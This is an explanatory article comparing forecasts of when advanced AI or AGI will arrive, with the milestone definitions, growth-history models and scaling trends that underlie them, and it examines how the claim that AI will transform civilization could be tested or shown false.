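# Assessing forecasts of advanced AI and the claim that it will transform civilization

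## What are forecasts of advanced AI predicting, and how far apart are they?

Forecasts of advanced AI, which people in the field call timelines, estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Company executives, academic researchers, economists and skilled amateur forecasters all publish dates. In late 2026, these dates range from 2027 to the end of the century, and one prominent executive says AGI is already here. Some forecasters also predict that such systems will change how societies produce and organize as deeply as farming or industry did.

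Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, separates three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then it spreads into widely used products. Later it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

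### The milestones, from least to most demanding

The least demanding milestone covers only programming. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AI company as having one if, when forced to choose, the company would lay off all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher passes a similar test for all of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. A company would rather rely on it entirely than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

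Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts, including those outside the AI company, at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures calls this "AGI" in its charts.

Most other definitions of AGI are somewhat less demanding. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most exact. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Under this definition, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor.

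High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) adds physical work and a stricter cost requirement. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term for unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) excludes tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and instructs respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A working robot plumber would therefore count even if nobody bought it. HLMI covers more kinds of work than Top-Expert-Dominating AI but compares machines with ordinary workers, so which of the two is harder to reach is a matter of judgment.

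Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. It ranks highest only because survey respondents treat it as the hardest milestone. Occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, so in principle FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey question is about what machines could do.

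Transformative AI has no fixed place in this order because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take that to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Transformative AI could come before HLMI if automating research were enough to bring it about, or decades after if institutions were slow to use the AI they had.

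### Mode, median, mean and conditions

A full forecast gives a probability for every year, so a forecaster who gives a single year leaves out most of what they believe. AI Impacts approximates a full forecast by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one.

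Here is an invented forecast, with all its probability on seven years to keep the sums short.

| Year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2045 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival by then | 10% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2029. The median, the first year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2032. The mean, the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is 2037. If the last 10% moved from 2070 to 2170, the mean would rise to 2047, but the mode and median would not change. If that last 10% stood for "never", there would be no mean, which is one good reason forecasters usually report medians.

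Real forecasts are skewed the same way, with a long tail of late years. Members of AI Futures gave one reason in a discussion of their model. They expect growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, so a disappointing year spreads the remaining probability over many later ones.

The title *AI 2027* shows how easily people mistake one of these figures for another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, so the scenario could miss its date without his forecast being wrong.

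Many forecasts are also conditional. The mid-2026 AI Futures update says that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government deliberately slowing it. It acknowledges that this had been unclear before, and that some of the forecasters' assumptions had differed from those in their documentation. Someone who agrees with every technical judgment but thinks a slowdown is likely would therefore expect later dates.

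LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median year of 2050 assumes that this happens. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional curve, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The panel's 75% year on that curve is 2065, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is noticeably later than the date in the headlines.

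### What company leaders and doubters have said

Executives rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had put it five to ten years off in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026, and acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and economists pay attention. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a high bar for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and a proposed test of whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could derive general relativity. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who spoke at Davos in January 2025 of AI "better than almost all humans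 at almost all tasks" within two to three years.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considers the field "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. R&D World (2026) quotes his definition of AGI as AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though with uneven skill. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thinks AGI has already been achieved, but by a much less demanding definition, which an AI agent meets if it builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

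Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both forecasts as missed. In November 2026, Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal forecast that AI would match or exceed the best experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027. International Business Times UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'* reports that Lin expects a gap between that point and mass job loss, partly because the world has too few robots.

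The skeptics' forecasts are closer to these than their reputations suggest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, are "deeply flawed imitators", and that AGI may be the wrong goal for now. But Marcus's dated prediction, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, is only that AGI will not come in 2026 or 2027, which is consistent with Hassabis's forecast. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, meaning a system that does any economically valuable task at human level or better. That would be around 2035, well before the LEAP experts' median. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. LeCun also dislikes the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is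 itself specialized.

### The forecasts side by side

One of the boldest recent forecasts gives a date for AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual review of the field and grades its predictions a year later. Eight of the nine in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a liability rule for purchases by AI agents. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone could grade this, contrasts it with a prediction from the year before, that a major retailer would take more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents. Agents did start shopping, but their share of sales fell short, so the report could record a miss. Lee allows that the ninth line may be more of a tenth-anniversary flourish than a measurement, and that the choice of definition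 largely determines the date. Both points are fair, but the prediction is still just as hard to grade. The glossary in the previous edition, Benaich (2025), in *2025年人工智能现状报告*, doesn't help much either, since it says AGI has no agreed definition and applies the term to machines that could match humans.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, defines AGI by a four-part test. The latest AI Impacts survey dates from December 2024, but its organizers published it only in September 2026. The survey figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business outlet. For the executives and the State of AI Report, the last date column gives a stated date, which may not be a median.

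| Forecaster | Milestone | Definition | Date made | Median or stated date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | AGI | Agent builds a short-lived app worth $1 billion | 2026 | Already here | R&D World |
| State of AI Report | AGI | None | October 2026 | 2027 | State of AI Report |
| Dario Amodei | Unnamed | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2025 | 2027–2028 | The Free Press Journal |
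| Greg Brockman | AGI | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | 2026 | Within a couple of years | R&D World |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Company would sooner lose its engineers than its coding AI | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | AI Futures |
| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Same | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Lee |
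| Metaculus users | AGI | Four-part test that includes robotics | February 2026 | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 | Portfolio |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI | 90th-percentile professional, 90% of non-physical tasks | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | AGI | Same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
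| AI Impacts respondents | FAOL | Every occupation automatable | December 2024 | 2098 | Portfolio |

AI Futures described its dates as slightly earlier again in its mid-2026 update. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast for that update, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by 2035. Halstead's model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which seemed overconfident.

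### How much of the spread is about words

The largest gap in the table comes mostly from how the question was worded. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the organizers asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL. The two medians were 69 years apart in that round and 56 in the latest, even though both groups came from the same pool of researchers and the two events are logically almost identical. The organizers don't know why the gap is so large, but it makes 2098 hard to treat as anyone's considered forecast.

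Definitions explain much less of the remaining gap, because the harder milestone got the earlier date. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, lets AI fall short on a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost five times as much as people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050. LEAP also requires commercial sale and majority agreement among panelists, which would add some delay, but the main difference must come from who answered and how the organizers asked.

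People also disagree when the question leaves little room for interpretation. LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as scored by the evaluation group METR. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff see more of the technology, but people who expect little from AI seldom go to work there, so we can't tell from the gap who is right. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use the same definition and model, had forecasts two years apart in April.

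Amodei's phrase and LEAP's definition describe nearly the same kind of AI, but the dates forecast for it are more than twenty years apart. Most of that gap seems to reflect real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The uncertainty within each forecast is at least as wide. LEAP's experts, for example, give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives before 2100.

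### How individuals have moved

A panel's median forecast can shift just because different people answered. The forecasting company FutureSearch avoids this by following named individuals who have published at least two dated forecasts. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks their forecasts of when machines will be able to do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people.

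From 2023 to early 2025, most of those forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as did the Metaculus community, which the tracker includes alongside the individuals. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, every person who updated their forecast moved it earlier.

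80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* gives one reason forecasts moved later in 2025. Much of the recent improvement had come from letting models think for longer before answering. Going from no thinking time to a minute was practical, but the world lacks the chips to keep multiplying thinking time for everyday use, so the gain looked like a one-off. A FutureSearch author links the 2026 reversal to rapid progress at Anthropic.

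The tracker is imprecise. Its author concedes that a few forecasters fit the shared definition only loosely, and rounds the dates of all the forecasts to four points in time. The direction in which the forecasts have moved is more reliable than any single year on the chart. It is also a little embarrassing for the forecasters. The author admits to having a fair idea of which way the next revision will go, which should not be possible for someone who has already taken all the evidence into account.

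### What the forecasts rest on

Forecasters draw on several kinds of evidence, including trends, models and surveys. Trends are measured quantities, such as computing power or the length of task an AI can finish, which a forecaster extends into the future. Models add assumptions about how those quantities affect one another, especially about what happens once AI speeds up AI research. Surveys collect the judgments of researchers or skilled forecasters. These people may be using trends and models themselves, so agreement between a survey and a model is weaker confirmation than it seems.

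Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration on AGI itself.

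## What would make AI a civilizational transition, and could the claim be shown false?

Forecasting when AGI will arrive is separate from forecasting how much it would change. Some forecasters expect a change as large as the move to farming or to industry. They base this partly on what AI could do for research and partly on history, since economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice.

### Who makes the claim

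Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI uses the same comparison. He thought it left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI could meet it in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, without human help and at roughly human cost. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition directly. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

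Readers kept taking "transformative" to mean something smaller than intended. Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct this with charts of six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he points out that these measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change than the one that followed the first.

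Karnofsky later made a longer argument in *The "most important century" blog post series*. For most of history, he argues, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. That loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra wealth began making people richer instead of more numerous. AI that automates research could restore it, because people could spend the extra wealth on more AIs that do research. Karnofsky expects such AI this century. To those who find this too wild, he replies that present growth is already strange, since the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. This is a good reason to doubt that current growth can last, but it doesn't show whether growth will speed up before it slows down.

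In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make a more specific prediction, that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years unless people agree to slow it down. Their calculation begins when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers, which they expect within two decades. They estimate that total research effort would then have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. That figure allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers working in parallel partly duplicating each other's work.

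Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because experiments take time and laboratories need equipment, and the scenario still easily exceeds it. But the allowance for experiments is an assumption, and the one a skeptic would most want measured. In the newsletter of Forethought, the paper's publisher, they add that the acceleration may begin before 2030.

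*AI 2027* has the boldest schedule. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that superhuman AI's impact over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The scenario came out in 2025, so the prediction runs to about 2035, but the authors don't say how anyone would measure the impact. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within a year, though the authors think this could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

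Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, expects a change of similar size, but a slower one. His *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) describes a possible fourth age after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages, with the world economy growing by more than 10% a year. But he thinks AI will probably take decades to transform most of the economy. Farming spread at about a kilometer a year, and horses still pulled most plows nearly two centuries after the first steam engines. Some economists make speed part of the definition. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) describes transformative AI as causing a transition like the earlier ones, but in much less time.

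### Three levels of change

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" is still vague, and people also call electricity and even office software transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, separate three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI permanently changes most important areas, as electricity did.
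- Radically transformative AI does that and also sharply shifts the measures of human progress, as farming and industry did.

The names are confusing because "transformative" has two meanings. Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level. AI with an impact like electricity's would meet their definition of transformative but fall well short of Karnofsky's.

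A change at any level has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even one with the will, knowledge and resources. Above that minimum, the levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change). The two usually go together, but nuclear weapons show that a change can be extreme without being broad.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions are hard to test because they count AI as transformative if it has the *potential* for transformative effects. They use potential because nobody can know the actual effects in advance. That is sensible for planning, but potential may never be realized, so even a decade without such effects would not refute the label. A testable claim has to be about what happens. It could also be hard to tell whether AI caused a transformation, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear case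 of a single technology causing a revolution on this scale. If growth took off in 2040 while AI, robots and very cheap energy were all spreading, people would disagree about which was responsible.

### How much farming and industry sped up growth

The economist Robin Hanson offered the best-known yardstick for such revolutions. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides the history of world output into periods, or modes, each with a constant growth rate. These figures come from his preferred model, in a version revised in May 2000.

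| Mode | Began to dominate | World output doubles every | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats industrialization as a slow blending of old and new economies, with the new one contributing more than half only from 2020. Hanson estimates that if the next jump were as large as earlier ones, world output would double every one to two weeks. In the abstract of the paper's final version, he writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

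By this yardstick, the usual threshold for transformative AI is modest. A tenfold acceleration would be a small fraction of either earlier jump.

The extrapolation is fragile, though. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that matched history almost as well, and it allowed the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. His preferred model estimated that the next mode would arrive in 1976 or 1996, both already past. It also overestimated later growth. If industry's share reached half in 2020, world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year by then, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year.

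### One smooth curve or a few jumps

Other researchers see a single accelerating process where Hanson sees separate modes. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors noticed that world population had grown faster the larger it became. The economist Michael Kremer took up the idea in 1993, with a model in which more people produce more technology and better technology supports more people. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied a similar equation to world output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it, leaving out random shocks and depreciation, as

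growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Kremer's result for population was close to *B* = 1, so a population twice as large grew twice as fast. Roodman estimates 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC.

With *B* at 0.55, each doubling of output takes only about 68% as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next ones would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. This infinite series of doublings would take about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model puts the median date earlier, at 2047, because growth in recent decades has been slower than the long-run curve implies.

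Roodman acknowledges that output can't become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that output may rise enormously, perhaps because of AI, or that the system may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He also argues in the curve's favor that standard growth theory easily explains acceleration, but produces steady growth only if the modeler assumes something that grows steadily. The last two centuries of steady growth in rich countries may therefore be what needs explaining.

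They are also the best-measured part. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years, and later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of these ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* connects the slowdown to falling birth rates. As Karnofsky argues, that limit might not apply if machines could replace human workers.

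Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and thinks the ancient data are too weak to settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Hanson's output series has only 54 points, and for most of history it consists of population estimates converted into output on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. It seems quite possible that the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, which equals 909 years of growth in Hanson's farming mode. An error that large could easily make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't, or hide a real acceleration. Garfinkel suspects that growth within each era was messy, with a rough ceiling on its speed.

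Roodman replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that most of the criticism targeted *B* = 1, while any value above zero still leads to an explosion. But he conceded that his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, gave roughly a 10% chance of world output as high as it was in 1820, which hints at a jump. He also said the data were so bad that "it's not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight" than ordinary argument.

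The dispute matters less for AI than it first appears, because Hanson's jumps, if they continued, would lead to explosive growth just as Roodman's curve does, and either pattern could have ended with industrialization. Even if Garfinkel's objection is right, growth is far faster now than it was 1,000 years ago. This shows that such changes are possible, but not when the next one will happen.

### Five ways the claim could fail

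"AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution" combines at least five claims, and some could fail while others hold. For example, AI might do most jobs without speeding up science, or speed up science but change only a few industries. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi suggests tests for telling a real break from ordinary progress. One is whether labor markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. He gives no numbers, so two people could watch the same decade and disagree about the outcome. A stricter version would need a threshold and a date for each part.

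| Part | What to observe | Threshold | Date | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of 2016's paid work that AI can do unaided at about human cost | Work that earned over half of world wages | 2036 | Trials across occupations find a share well below half |
| Speed | A set of technical measures chosen in advance, such as battery costs and crop yields | A century's past improvement within ten years | Ten years after AI matches human research effort, and no later than 2055 | AI does most research, but the measures improve at their old pace |
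| Breadth | Output per hour in each major sector | Twice the earlier growth trend in most sectors for five years | 2040 | The gains stay in software and a few office industries |
| Size | Annual growth of world output | Above 30% | 2035 for *AI 2027*, 2100 for the century-long claim | Growth stays in single digits |
| Irreversibility | What happens when a country or industry gives up AI | No motivated group could go back | Ten years after wide adoption | A large economy drops AI from a major sector without lasting loss |

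The capability threshold comes from Karnofsky, the speed threshold from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and the irreversibility test follows Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. The 30% mark comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report by the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) on whether such growth is plausible this century. At 30% a year, the economy would double in about two years and eight months. The breadth threshold is arbitrary, and another number would do as well, as long as someone fixed it beforehand.

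Speed is the hardest part to measure because technological progress has no agreed unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine didn't advance, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. That may be reasonable as a statement about averages, but unless the measures are chosen in advance, advocates can pick the fields that succeeded and skeptics can pick any that stalled.

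Growth in output is easier to measure but may not reflect the largest changes. If AI caused a catastrophe that killed most people, output would collapse even though AI had transformed civilization. Karnofsky's series explicitly includes terrible outcomes as well as good ones. A low growth rate therefore counts against the claim only if population, health and political control have also stayed roughly the same.

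Makrehchi also objects on historical grounds that no past upheaval was a true singularity, because institutions eventually absorbed even the printing press and nuclear weapons. But farming and industry weren't singularities in that sense either, so a change could be as large as those and people could still learn to govern it.

### Can advocates always move the date?

Someone who predicts that AI will eventually transform civilization can always say that it hasn't happened yet. A contributor to *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a further problem with Karnofsky's broadest claim. Without criteria for a century's importance, no critic can show that this one falls short. The objection seems right about the phrase "most important century," but it is much weaker against Karnofsky's capability test, which is about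 jobs and wages.

A testable forecast needs a measurable threshold as well as a date. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that within a century or so, the economy will begin doubling every month or faster, after a transition lasting no more than five years. The threshold is precise, but the date is loose. A reader replied that if growth surged in 2130, Hanson would be right but most people who remembered the prediction would be dead. *AI 2027* gives a near date but no stated measure of impact. If world output were growing by 8% a year in 2035, its authors and critics could both claim to have been right.

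Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to show false. Karnofsky gave *at least* a 10% chance by 2036, so if nothing happens by then, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast. Muehlhauser adds that the effects need not have appeared by that date and might only be more or less "locked in," which nobody could check in 2036.

A confident forecast loses more credibility if it is wrong. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to an advocate who puts the chance of 30% growth by 2035 at 80% and a skeptic who puts it at 10%. The advocate has then given a 20% chance to that growth not happening, and the skeptic 90%. If it doesn't happen, the reader should lower the advocate's weight from 50% to about 18%. An advocate who gave no date would have lost no credibility, but the reader would also have had no reason to believe them more if growth had surged.

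Von Foerster's equation, for example, predicted that world population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation came closer than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it only around 1993. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), it implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, while the United Nations counted about 8.2 billion in 2024. Someone checking the forecast in 1985 would have been impressed, but by 2000 they could already have seen that it was failing.

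Researchers continued to predict an explosion after that forecast, but with different dates. Hanson's best fit of this kind of curve to world output reached infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years, and Roodman's median is 2047. These researchers used different data and methods, so the dates aren't repeated revisions of a single forecast. Still, if researchers can keep using this kind of curve after several wrong dates, the next date it produces deserves less trust.

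The mechanism is easier to specify than the date. Von Foerster's forecast failed because people had fewer children even as they grew richer. Karnofsky accounts for that failure by claiming that AI will restore the link between wealth and ideas. His argument would fail if AI did most of the world's research for ten years and technology improved no faster than before, whether that decade began in 2030 or 2060. An advocate could still insist that AI wasn't yet doing most of the research, so the test needs a final date as well as a starting event.

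### Nate Silver's scale

LEAP took a simpler approach and asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for a change as large as the rise of humans.

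In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts gave these average probabilities, with superforecasters close behind.

| Impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 7 or below (the remainder) | 30% | 34.5% |

Electricity is also Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of their middle level, so the outcome these experts consider most likely would fall short of Karnofsky's claim. If Level 9 is the right threshold for that claim, the experts give it a 35% chance of coming true within 14 years.

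The panel had answered the same question in summer 2025. Among people who took part both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose Level 7 in 2025 and Level 8 in 2026. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. The experts' shift is small, and it could partly reflect people reading the scale differently the second time.

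The scale helps by giving the claim a date and a probability, but judges in 2040 would still have to decide what counts as Level 9, and they could disagree even if they accepted all the same economic statistics. The scale also doesn't show whether an impact is good or bad, or whether it is deep in one area or shallow everywhere. Averaging the levels can mislead too, because it treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture.

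The experts' median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists by 2039, yet on average they give a 35% chance that AI's impact will be at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. These answers may not conflict, because a few very confident people can pull an average far from the median. Some experts may also think, as Karnofsky does, that AI could transform the world before it matches people at everything. Or they may be using "technology of the millennium" more loosely than a historian of farming would. The published percentages aren't enough to determine which of these explanations apply.

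## What can scaling trends say about dates?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends in AI mainly use four quantities. Two are inputs to training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation. The other two, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, measure what the trained models can do. Forecasting a date from any of these requires a starting value, a growth rate and a threshold that would count as advanced AI, and the threshold is usually the weakest part.

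### Computing power and better algorithms

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its researchers also found that the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from five to 14 months. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 13-fold a year.

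However, nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires. More effective compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text, but there is no formula for how much that improves its ability to debug a program or choose an experiment. Many forecasters therefore prefer to extrapolate trends in what models can do.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a score for each model, so it can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch set the index's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's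 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

Progress seems to have sped up in 2024, around the time companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) because computers can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, did not accelerate in the same way. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

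Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such scale can show whether AI is improving exponentially. To do so, the scale would need each extra point to represent the same increase in ability, just as each extra degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI has this property, so an apparent speed-up could be an artifact of the scale. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by asking when models will pass a specific test rather than how much better they have become.

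The two output measures, Epoch's index and METR's time horizon, roughly agree on the rate of progress. The author and investor Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponded to a gain of about five points on Epoch's index among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly what METR measures. But both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so despite agreeing, they could be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

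### How METR measures a time horizon

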